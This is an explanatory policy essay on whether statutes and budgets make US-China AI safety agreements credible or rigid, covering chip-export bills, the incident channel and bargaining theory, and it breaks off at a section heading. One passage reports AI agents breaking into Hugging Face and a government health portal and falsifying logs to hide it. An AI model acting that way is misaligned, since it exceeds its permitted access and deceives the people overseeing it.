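# Whether domestic laws and fixed budgets make AI safety agreements credible or rigid

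## What AI safety agreements ask of governments, and where laws and budgets come in

In an AI safety agreement, governments promise each other to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. A government might promise to report serious incidents, admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, cap the size of training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), or fund an institute that tests models before their release. The government that receives such a promise has to decide whether to believe it. Both governments also risk promising the wrong thing, because a cap or test that seems sensible when they agree to it may no longer make sense two years later.

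Domestic law and public money affect both problems. Private companies build most of the advanced AI, so a government that makes one of these promises is mostly promising what those companies will do. In incident reporting, for example, when a company's AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) breaks into a stranger's network, the company will often know first, and its government may have little to pass on beyond what the company chooses to tell it. Foreign inspectors need a law that obliges the owner of a data centre to let them in. A cap on training runs needs a law that binds the firms doing the training, a penalty for breaking it, and an office able to measure the computation. A testing institute needs a budget, and in most countries the legislature votes on the budget every year.

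### Commitment, credibility and rigidity

Suppose a woman and her brother agree to buy a flat together in two years, each bringing half of the deposit. In January she fully means to save, but she knows that by June she will want a holiday instead. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the policy it is best to promise today is not the one a person or government will want to carry out later. To guard against this, the woman puts the money into an account with a heavy charge for early withdrawal. This is a commitment, a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Her brother can see the account, which makes her promise credible, meaning that he expects her to keep it because she would lose money by breaking it.

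The next winter her boiler fails, and the charge that reassured her brother stops her from getting at the money, so she is left without heating. Her commitment is rigid, meaning that she cannot change it in time when circumstances or knowledge change.

A government that promises to hold back a dangerous training run when there is little competition will be less willing to keep that promise once a rival seems to be ahead. Leaders also change, so a foreign government may receive a promise from one president and have to rely on another to keep it. The usual way to make a promise outlast such changes is a statutory commitment (a duty, ban or power set by an act of the legislature, which only another act can remove).

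### Three kinds of domestic law

Some laws prevent negotiators from offering a particular concession. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China. If Congress passed it, no American negotiator could offer those chips in return for inspections, however good the deal.

Other laws give a government the power to deliver a concession. The clearest American candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model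 by emergency order, on finding that the work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". If the bill became law, a president could promise Beijing a flow of incident reports and a halt to a training run in an emergency. The emergency power would not let the president promise a standing cap on training runs, because each use would require a finding of imminent danger.

Other laws reserve or withhold money. The US Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, which is the legislature's permission to spend a sum on a purpose, usually for one year. A president who promises ten years of joint testing therefore needs Congress to approve the money about ten times, and most of those votes will fall to future Congresses. A legislature can also make a budget-locked commitment, either by setting money aside for several years or by barring officials from spending anything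 on a given purpose.

One law can serve several of these purposes, and which it serves may depend on the bargain a negotiator wants. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their bill would bar the release of superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human abilities, and would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. It would let a negotiator who promised China such a pause deliver it, but would prevent the negotiator from offering to end the pause early in exchange for something else.

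### Treaties, executive agreements and declarations

The form of an international agreement also affects its force at home. Ratification is the domestic approval a government needs before an agreement binds it, and for a US treaty it requires two-thirds of the senators present. The treaty then ranks as federal law, though courts cannot enforce many treaties until Congress passes an act to implement them. The president can conclude an executive agreement without the two-thirds vote. Such an agreement can bind the United States internationally, but the president can carry it out only with powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give him. A political declaration creates no legal duty, so it needs no legislature's approval, and the next government can drop it without breaking any law.

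A more formal agreement can have less effect than an informal one. In Britain, a treaty changes nobody's legal rights until Parliament legislates, so a treaty without a statute may affect a British AI company less than an informal declaration backed by an existing regulator.

### The dialogue and the incident channel between the United States and China

The most prominent current arrangement looks like a political declaration, judging by its public record. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the terms from a White House fact sheet, which sets the next meeting for November at the latest. It adds that it was unclear which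 incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. China's foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

China and the United States differ on when their AI dialogue began. China's commerce ministry told reporters on 24 September that a first round had already taken place within the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side counted the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If the AI talks share officials and procedures with the trade talks, as the Chinese account suggests, their progress may also depend on how the trade talks go. The current trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits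 Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on a threshold for notifying each other through the channel. He also thought the work would need dedicated technical staff, which means a budget line for salaries. A likely trigger, he said, would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

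VOA recounts how nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the US government would have depended heavily on OpenAI to volunteer the facts. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, but no federal frontier AI statute requires them to report such incidents to the national government.

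It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but no public account of the meeting or its results seems to have appeared by early December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, had hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human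 control but no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz. The same article raises the question of whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would count as human involvement, or whether someone would have to confirm every strike. It also mentions a narrower pledge that Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

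The Shenzhen understanding is a very weak commitment. It has no published text and no announced method of checking, and neither government has pointed to a statute or a budget behind it. Both may well keep it anyway, since few generals want a machine to start a war. But in that case the promise mainly describes what each side would have done without it, and doesn't indicate what either would do if the incentives changed. Trump illustrated the difficulty when he told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports the remark and notes that Trump has two years left in office.

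Nobody seems to expect a stronger agreement soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The White House accord and the new Congress

On 29 September, days after Xi's visit, Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. It largely concerns measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and it allows for later regulation. The accord gives foreign governments useful evidence of what the companies say they will accept, but it is a weak guarantee because a signatory can change its mind without breaking any law.

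By contrast, the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 over the providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots. Under the EU's AI Act, whose timetable the Union revised in July, the Commission can demand information from these providers, fine them, and evaluate their models. If it promised a foreign partner that it would investigate a dangerous model, it would at least have the legal power to do so.

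The US government may acquire comparable means, but getting the votes in Congress would be difficult. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take over in January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote, so Democrats would need four Republicans. The president can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

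Trump has given little sign that he would sign a restrictive bill. In Shenzhen he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he had said earlier, after the September summit, that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He has also said that the technology needs watching. In its March legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices and respect intellectual property, among other aims. AP's list of those aims does not include incident reporting or the testing of frontier models.

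The FRONTIER Act shows how this affects the content of a law. Its Democratic co-author, Congresswoman Lori Trahan, has been reworking it in recent weeks, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. It would override only state laws that are less strict. A negotiator could promise more with that version than with the original, but it would be harder to pass because the changes may lose Republican votes that the bill needs.

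There is also pressure to restrain AI. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", and House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. But AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse and need to be reintroduced. A Chinese official judging American promises in December 2026 therefore has no good way of knowing whether the president, who rejects restraints on AI, or the incoming majority, which may try to legislate them, will prevail.

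### Two views of what legislation does to a promise

One school of thought holds that law makes such promises believable. A president can abandon a declaration in an afternoon, but Congress has to repeal a statute in public, usually over months, so the other government can watch the attempt and respond. A statute also binds companies, which a conversation between two leaders does not. On this view, the September and November understandings are vague because governments tend to avoid specific promises when they lack the domestic means to keep them.

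The opposing view is that laws lock in guesses about a fast-moving technology. A statute reflects what legislators believed about AI in a particular year, and it stays binding after those beliefs go out of date. The Sanders-Casar bill illustrates the danger. As Crowell & Moring summarise it, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Agents broke into secured systems this summer, and AP describes today's frontier models as writing their own internal code. Parts of a definition meant for a future machine therefore seem to fit machines that companies already run, though whether the whole definition fits them depends on how the full bill combines its criteria. If Congress enacted such a definition and it proved wrong, the same divided legislature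 would have to correct it.

Both camps agree that a statute is hard to change. They disagree about whether a government is more likely to want to escape a good promise or to be stuck with a bad one, and about which would be worse. The answer may differ from one promise to another. A duty to report break-ins by AI agents would probably still make sense after several generations of models. A cap written as a fixed amount of computation could fail much sooner, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount.

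## How a law at home changes the deals a negotiator can strike

Suppose an American envoy offers China a limited supply of advanced chips in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, and China asks for more chips. If the envoy is free to agree, China can keep pressing because it expects him to give way rather than let the talks collapse. If a statute forbids him to offer more, and Congress clearly won't change it in time, pressing him is useless, and China must choose between the chips the law allows and no deal.

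The economist Thomas Schelling set out this reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). "The power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions," he wrote. His idea, which political scientists call the Schelling conjecture, is that a constraint at home can win a negotiator better terms abroad. For this to work, the other side must be able to see the constraint, and it must be evident that the legislature will not remove it during the talks. A statute that the president may waive would do badly on the second condition, since the Chinese could press for the waiver. Schelling also warned that talks break down if a fixed position demands more than the other side can give.

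### Two negotiations at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), the standard account of how domestic politics affects international deals, describes international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader negotiates both with foreign governments and with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home who have to approve any deal. The win-set is the set of all international deals they would approve in a straight yes-or-no vote.

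Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any decision at home that a deal needs to take effect, even without a formal vote. If a debtor government agrees to an austerity programme and its trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. AI companies may similarly be able to block a government's promise to share incident reports, as long as no federal law compels them to report.

A deal has to fall inside both countries' win-sets, so large win-sets make agreement more likely. But a leader with a large win-set is also easier to pressure into concessions, because the other side knows how much he could get approved. If one country's win-set shrinks a little, the deals it likes least drop out, and whatever the two sides agree on will suit it better. If it shrinks further, the two win-sets no longer overlap and no deal is possible. American negotiators used a
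 small win-set to their advantage in the 1970s, when they told Panama repeatedly that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The lack of overlap appeared in the long talks between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, where one capital or the other rejected several tentative agreements before the war of 1982.

A negotiator's win-set, the range of deals that would be ratified at home, is smaller when people there would lose little if the talks failed, because they have less reason to vote yes. A two-thirds voting requirement also leaves fewer acceptable deals than a simple majority. Negotiators can change their own win-sets. Jimmy Carter's White House widened its win-set for the Panama treaty by offering wavering senators public works projects. A leader who wants to look immovable may instead stir up public feeling against concessions, but may then find it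 hard to sell a compromise to the same public.

Putnam argues that a leader who can get anything approved at home can't plausibly claim that his hands are tied, so diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to use that excuse than diplomats from a democracy. In talks between Washington and Beijing, this should help the Americans get better terms. But the US government's weaker control over approval at home also makes foreign governments warier of dealing with it.

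Disagreement at home can also enlarge a win-set. Suppose 45% of legislators would accept only a deal that trades chips for inspections, another 45% would accept only one that trades tariff cuts for inspections, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each deal then has 55% support, so the negotiator can offer both. If 90% instead would accept only the chip deal, the tariff deal is impossible. Putnam's main historical case partly fits this pattern. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and Carter promised to free American oil prices. A powerful minority in each government already wanted what the other countries were asking for, and the summit gave that minority the support it had lacked.

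### Refusing to deliver and being unable to deliver

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a leader could keep a promise but chooses to break it, from involuntary defection, in which the leader wants to keep it but can't get the necessary approval. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that raised the duty on certain imports, but Congress refused to approve the change. To reassure trading partners, Congress guaranteed in the Trade Act of 1974 that it would vote on later agreements as a whole, without amending them.

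Incident reporting could fail in either way. If a president promised Beijing regular reports but Congress never passed a law requiring companies to supply them, the defection would be involuntary. If the law existed but the president ordered officials to stop passing the reports on, it would be voluntary. Chinese officials might struggle to tell which had happened, especially since a leader who changes his mind has good reason to blame the legislature.

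A small win-set raises the risk of involuntary defection, which can reduce the advantage that Schelling described. A government that doubts whether a deal will pass in the other country values it less and asks for more in return. It may also exaggerate its doubts to get a better offer. The ideal constraint for a negotiator would therefore make the proposed deal certain to pass and a slightly more generous one certain to fail. Carter tried to create that impression before the Bonn summit. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn to help persuade the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that freeing oil prices immediately was politically impossible but that freeing them by 1981 was feasible.

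A limit already written into a statute comes close to this ideal. Everyone can read it before the talks begin, so the negotiator is unlikely to promise too much by mistake. If the limit is too tight, the talks fail before anyone acts on a promise that can't be kept. If approval instead depends on a vote after the talks, both sides have to guess what will pass.

### A worked example

A simple example shows how a limit can help or hurt. Suppose China would admit American inspectors to its data centres in return for x points of access to advanced chips. The United States values the inspections at 60 points and loses one point for each point of chip access it grants, so it gains 60 − x. China loses m points by admitting inspectors, so it gains x − m and will refuse any offer below m. Without a deal, neither side gains anything.

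Congress has to legislate before anyone in Washington knows m, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50. Washington learns m during the talks, but nobody can change the law until they end. We assume the two sides settle halfway between m and the most the United States can concede.

Without a law, the United States could concede up to 60 points before the deal became worthless to it. China never needs more than 50, so a deal is certain. On average, China needs 30 and the sides settle at 45, so each gains 15 points, for a total of 30.

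Suppose a statute caps the concession at 40. The sides reach a deal only if m is 40 or less, which happens 75% of the time. In those cases m averages 25, the sides settle at 32.5 on average, and the United States gains 27.5. Including the failures, its expected gain is 0.75 × 27.5, or about 20.6. The law makes the United States better off on average, even though it rules out some deals both sides would have wanted. With a cap of 20, the United States gains an average of 42.5 points per deal, but the sides reach a deal only a quarter of the time. Its expected gain falls to 10.6, which is worse than having no law.

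| Cap on the concession | Chance of a deal | Expected US gain | Expected Chinese gain | Joint gain | US gain under Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 50 | 100% | 20 | 10 | 30 | 15.6 |
| 40 | 75% | 20.6 | 5.6 | 26.25 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 25% | 10.6 | 0.6 | 11.25 | 10 |

Most of the benefit to the United States comes from a fairly loose cap. A cap of 50 raises its expected gain from 15 to 20 without preventing any deals. Tightening the cap to 40 adds only 0.6 points to that gain and lowers the two countries' combined expected gain by 3.75. The best cap for the United States is about 43, which gives it an expected gain of 20.8.

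To choose that number, however, Congress has to know roughly what China would accept. Suppose it has underestimated China's minimum by 20 points, so that m really lies between 30 and 70. With a cap of 40, the United States can then expect 5.6 points, the same as with no law, but the chance of a deal drops from 75% to 25% and China loses almost all of its expected share.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the sides meet halfway, which implies that China treats the legal cap as the end of the bargaining range and splits the difference from there. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) uses much the same assumption to explain why the conjecture should hold. John Nash proposed another rule, under which the parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. Here that means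 sharing the gains equally, unless the law forbids so large a concession, in which case they settle at the cap. Under this rule, any cap between 35 and 50 gives the United States an expected 15.6 points, the most any cap can give it. The same statute could thus be worth more than five points to the United States or less than one, depending on whether China splits the difference from the cap or treats it only as a limit on the concession.

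### What happens when the assumptions change

Only one country in the example is constrained. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models talks in which both negotiators answer to people at home. If one faces a high constraint and the other only a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. This result assumes each side knows how constrained the other is. When they are uncertain, the opposite of Schelling's prediction can happen. The talks may also drag on until both sides are worse off than if neither had been constrained.

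Uncertainty can also help a negotiator by allowing him to bluff. Clark and colleagues point out that negotiators can learn more about each other than about a foreign legislature. A foreign negotiator may therefore believe a claim that Congress would never accept a given concession, even when it would. Whether such bluffing works depends on who is uncertain. In a model where the uncertainty lies between a country's own negotiator and its legislature, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff found that bluffing works only in narrow circumstances. William Clark and Erick Duchesne found wider scope for it when they assumed that the foreign government was the uncertain party. If a cap is published, a negotiator can bluff about little except whether Congress would amend it for a good enough offer.

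These results raise the question of whether a leader would choose to be constrained. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, models a negotiator who can give someone else on his own side a veto. He will refuse if the foreign country is unsure what he wants and the other person's views are too far from his own. Otherwise, he will grant the veto to a surprisingly wide range of people. One reason is that the foreign government learns more from the veto about what his side will accept, which can help the two countries secure gains they would otherwise miss.

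Unlike a statute, a legislature can bargain. In Putnam's account, legislators only compare the deal in front of them with no deal. If they prefer every possible deal to none, they approve whatever arrives and have no effect on the terms. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, allows them to look ahead. Two negotiators take turns making offers, delay leaves everyone worse off, and the legislature can reject one offer in the hope of a better one. Patient legislators who prefer their own negotiator's proposal then improve his terms, even though they would rather accept any deal than none.

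The effect disappears if the legislature doesn't care which of the two proposals it gets. It can also become a loss for both negotiators when they are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide. In one of Humphreys' numerical examples, the negotiators would receive 9 and 10 units without a ratification vote. If they must satisfy a patient legislature, they receive 8.3 and 9.7, because one of them gives up the least by winning the vote with a change that hurts the other.

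Humphreys also shows that the benefit of disagreement at home depends on its subject. Suppose the American and Chinese presidents disagree about how many chips China should get. A Congress that wants to sell fewer chips than the American president does will help him, since the Chinese have to satisfy Congress too. But suppose both presidents want to keep incident reports confidential and Congress wants them published. The Chinese could then win votes in Congress by offering publication, which would not benefit the American president. Where the two negotiators already agree, a negotiator does better if his own side is united.

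Most of these models treat bargaining as a contest over how to divide something, but AI safety is partly a shared good, because each country benefits if the other prevents a dangerous incident. Economists have modelled a similar problem, in which two countries bargain over how much each will contribute to limiting climate change. In their model, if the legislature has to ratify the agreement, as in the American system, contributions never exceed what the governments would have agreed without a domestic constraint. If the government instead answers to voters at the next election, as in most parliamentary systems, contributions can be higher. When a ratification vote wins a country better terms, it may therefore do so by letting that country contribute less, which leaves the shared problem no better managed.

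### Evidence from trade and treaty talks

The conjecture is hard to test because countries with many constraints at home also differ from other countries in many other ways. For example, Clark and Duchesne argue that Canadian negotiators accepted terms favouring the United States in the two countries' free trade agreement partly because they believed Congress would accept nothing else. But Canada also depended far more on trade with the United States than the United States did on trade with Canada, which might have led to the same terms.

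Clark and colleagues therefore examine the European Union and the United States, whose economies were almost the same size in 1997, at about $8.1 trillion and $7.8 trillion. EU negotiators face an extra layer of approval. The European Commission bargains under a mandate from the member governments, which answer to interests in their own countries and then accept or reject the result.

The numerical evidence comes from Duchesne's 1997 study of Section 301, an American law that authorises retaliation against unfair trade practices. The study covers 75 disputes between 1975 and 1993, 20 of them against the EU. American negotiators had less success against opponents with heavy constraints at home, and did much better against Japan than against the EU. When Japan's government held a majority in parliament, no other institution could veto a deal.

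Size may also explain part of this gap. Relative to their economies, Japan was about four times as exposed to a break in trade as the United States, whereas the EU and the United States were about equally exposed. Clark and colleagues accept that this balance may account for some of Europe's success. Another study they cite, by Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Elliott, is hard to reconcile with the conjecture that more vetoes mean more strength. It covers 91 cases from 1974 to 1994 and finds that American success rose over time, especially against the EU. The EU was gaining members in those years, so American success should have fallen if the conjecture were right.

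Treaty talks inside the EU allow a closer comparison, because many governments bargain over the same text. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, studied the negotiations that led to the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam. In each of the 15 parliaments, they identified the party whose votes would decide ratification, and used opinion polls of its voters to estimate its position on each subject. They counted a government as constrained on a subject if this party leaned against closer integration. By that measure, the 15 governments together had 33 constraints on policy, but only five on institutions and procedures.

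König and Slapin find that sceptical parliaments could strengthen their governments, perhaps more than the right to make the first proposal did. The governments that did best had a sceptical parliament and were moderately divided from it, while highly divided governments did poorly. This pattern resembles the worked example, where a cap of 40 helps the United States and a cap of 20 hurts it.

The design of the study weakens this support. König and Slapin represent constraints as patience in their bargaining model. A government constrained on four of six possible subjects gets a patience score of four-sixths. Patient bargainers do better in models of this kind, so part of the link between constraint and strength is an assumption. The voters' answers are also only a rough guide to how a party would have voted on ratification.

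In an earlier study of the same treaty, Simon Hug and Thomas König found that countries constrained on more subjects gained more from the outcome. They also found that governments had dropped contentious subjects during the negotiations, which left every country better off than before the treaty. If legislators in Washington and ministries in Beijing each ruled out the subjects they cared about most, an AI agreement might likewise become easy to ratify because it left out the matters that made it worth negotiating.

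### Chips and incident reports

This evidence supports a weaker version of the conjecture. A visible, fairly loose constraint probably helps a negotiator when the other side badly wants a deal. The case for tight constraints is much weaker, and it is uncertain how much even a loose one helps. The tests also come from trade disputes and negotiations among European partners, and governments that regard each other as military rivals may find it easier to walk away from a deal.

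For chip exports, much depends on how Congress views a failure to reach a deal. Many members would be content to sell China no advanced chips, so they would lose little if the talks collapsed. Humphreys' more encouraging results assume that the legislature wants some deal, and Congress may not. A limit that still allowed a substantial offer might improve American terms, but a complete ban, such as the chip bill now before Congress, is a cap of zero. That would rule out a deal in the worked example, where China never accepts less than 10 points.

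Schelling's reasoning helps much less with incident reports. The United States wants information from China and has to offer information in return. The lack of a federal reporting law does constrain the president, but it prevents him from promising reliable reports, which would be useful to both countries. China can't respond by accepting a smaller American concession, as it might with chips, because it would be bargaining for those reports.

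The conjecture also assumes that the legislature is more reluctant than the negotiator to make concessions. The incoming Democratic majority may be more eager than Trump to restrain AI. Putnam notes that a leader can block a deal his own country would ratify, as Woodrow Wilson did when he refused the reservations that would probably have carried the Treaty of Versailles through the Senate. But if refusing a popular deal would threaten the leader's position at home, the foreign government gains leverage over him. A Congress that pressed for an AI agreement could therefore make one more likely but weaken the president's bargaining position on its terms.

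## Laws that forbid concessions: chip exports, the Wolf Amendment and Jackson-Vanik

Congress has several times barred presidents from making concessions to rival powers. In 1974 it withheld normal trade terms from the Soviet Union because Moscow restricted emigration. In 2011 it stopped NASA and the White House science office from working with China. As of December 2026, it is close to banning the sale of the best American AI chips to Chinese companies. These laws differ most in their waivers, the provisions that let someone, usually the president, set the ban aside.

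### The chip bills before Congress

None of the chip bills had become law by 4 December 2026. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that day that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, and that his was the last approval their sponsors needed. Negotiators had not yet published the final text and both houses still had to vote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

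The Chip Security Act would allow exports of advanced chips only with some means of tracking their location or monitoring a customer's stock. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, which come largely from Dutch and Japanese companies. American officials would first ask allied governments to adopt matching export controls, and if an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. This gives American diplomats something like the tied hands that Schelling described, since they can tell the Dutch that the law leaves them no choice. An earlier draft would also have stopped the Dutch firm ASML from servicing certain machines in China. Eastland reports that the latest draft allows this with American permission, which a president could grant or refuse.

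The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), introduced by the Republican committee chairman Brian Mast, began as a system for reviewing chip sales. The original bill would have required a separate licence for each sale of a powerful data-centre chip to China. The Commerce Department would have had to send the application to two congressional committees 30 days before approving it, and Congress could then have stopped the sale by enacting a joint resolution. But the president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would have needed two-thirds of each house to stop a sale he was determined to allow.

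That bill would also have frozen all licences until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy on chips. It set no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would have controlled when the freeze ended. The harder obstacle was that each application would have needed officials to certify that the buyer would never support China's armed forces, even indirectly. An honest official might struggle to sign that for a large Chinese technology company. The bill didn't include a presidential waiver, though a president whose officials were willing to sign anyway would have had little need for one.

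### From a review to a ban

Mast's committee approved a stricter version in January by 42 votes to 2. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that this version added a higher threshold, above which Commerce could not allow any sales to China. In June, Mast offered a similar text as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would make Commerce deny every licence for a "restricted" chip, with no end date and no waiver. The House passed its defence bill without comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, but the ban remained in a proposed Senate amendment.

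The June text restricts a chip if its "total processing performance", a measure of computing power used in export rules, reaches 21,000. Nvidia's H200, which the Trump administration has allowed some Chinese companies to buy, falls below that threshold, while its newer Blackwell chips exceed it. Commerce could still license the H200 after a 30-day wait, so a president could still offer H200 sales as a concession.

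That offer would lose value over time. The June text also restricts any data-centre chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and scores 4,800 or more, far below the H200's score. Nvidia could not seek permission to sell China a new chip as powerful as the H200. In 2028, a negotiator could offer only powerful chips that were already on the market at the start of 2026.

Reports of the latest version differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues call it permanent, while Eastland describes a ban of "at least 18 months". Under the June text the ban never expires, but Commerce may change the definition of a restricted chip starting 24 months after the administration delivers its strategy. It would first have to consult Congress and win a majority vote on a committee of several agencies, and the change could not harm national security. Mast's original bill allowed changes to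 its definition after 18 months. Both accounts could be right if the negotiators have gone back to that period, since the ban would be permanent but the executive could change which chips it covers after 18 months.

Those six months could decide whether Trump can offer China a Blackwell chip before his term ends on 20 January 2029. With a 24-month wait, he could move the boundary only if his administration delivered its strategy by 20 January 2027, a few weeks after the bill's likely passage. With an 18-month wait, it would have until July 2027. If the administration missed the deadline, the Chinese would know that Trump could not deliver such a chip without a new act of Congress.

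The June text would also cancel every licence Commerce has already granted for covered chips. Commerce approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. If that clause becomes law, Congress will have taken back something a president had granted, and Chinese officials would have reason to discount his next offer, even one about chips he could still legally license.

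### Chips as something to trade

The Trump administration has already used export controls in bargaining. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip, to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. That November it agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, while China suspended new controls on rare earths.

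David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wanted to preserve this freedom. In January he endorsed a social media post that said Mast's bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". The White House has since softened its opposition. By November it had added its own provisions aimed at Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, but had not endorsed the amended bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

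Many in Congress want to keep chip export controls out of negotiations because a president might trade them away. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit in September, Senator Chuck Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the policy should be set by legislation rather than in talks with China that include technology executives. The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history.

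One argument for a statute is that the executive changes its own rules quickly. Trump's administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that would have extended chip restrictions worldwide. Then, on 16 November 2026, it issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that such chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". A later Commerce Secretary could withdraw that rule without his approval.

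Trading chips for safety promises is also risky, because the United States couldn't get the chips back if China later expelled the inspectors it had admitted in return. Access to rented computing would be safer to trade. If Chinese developers used American chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, Washington could order the owner to cut them off, although the developers would keep any models they had already trained. But the updated AI OVERWATCH Act would ban remote access to the most advanced chips as well, according to Lau and colleagues. That would remove the concession the United States could most easily withdraw if China broke the deal.

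It is hard to tell how much China values American chips. Companies applied to send it 3.4 million of them in the six months covered by the licensing records, and Commerce approved about a quarter. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top AI laboratories have complained of a shortage of computing power. Yet Nvidia has said that licences for the H200 attracted little interest, according to Roll Call, and it has stopped shipping that chip to China. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to a former congressman's article in Townhall, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted for the 1998 satellite export law but now argues that bans push customers towards foreign suppliers. Huawei's growth suggests that American chips may be worth less to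 China in a few years, though the figures don't show that export controls caused that growth.

### How the bans look from Beijing

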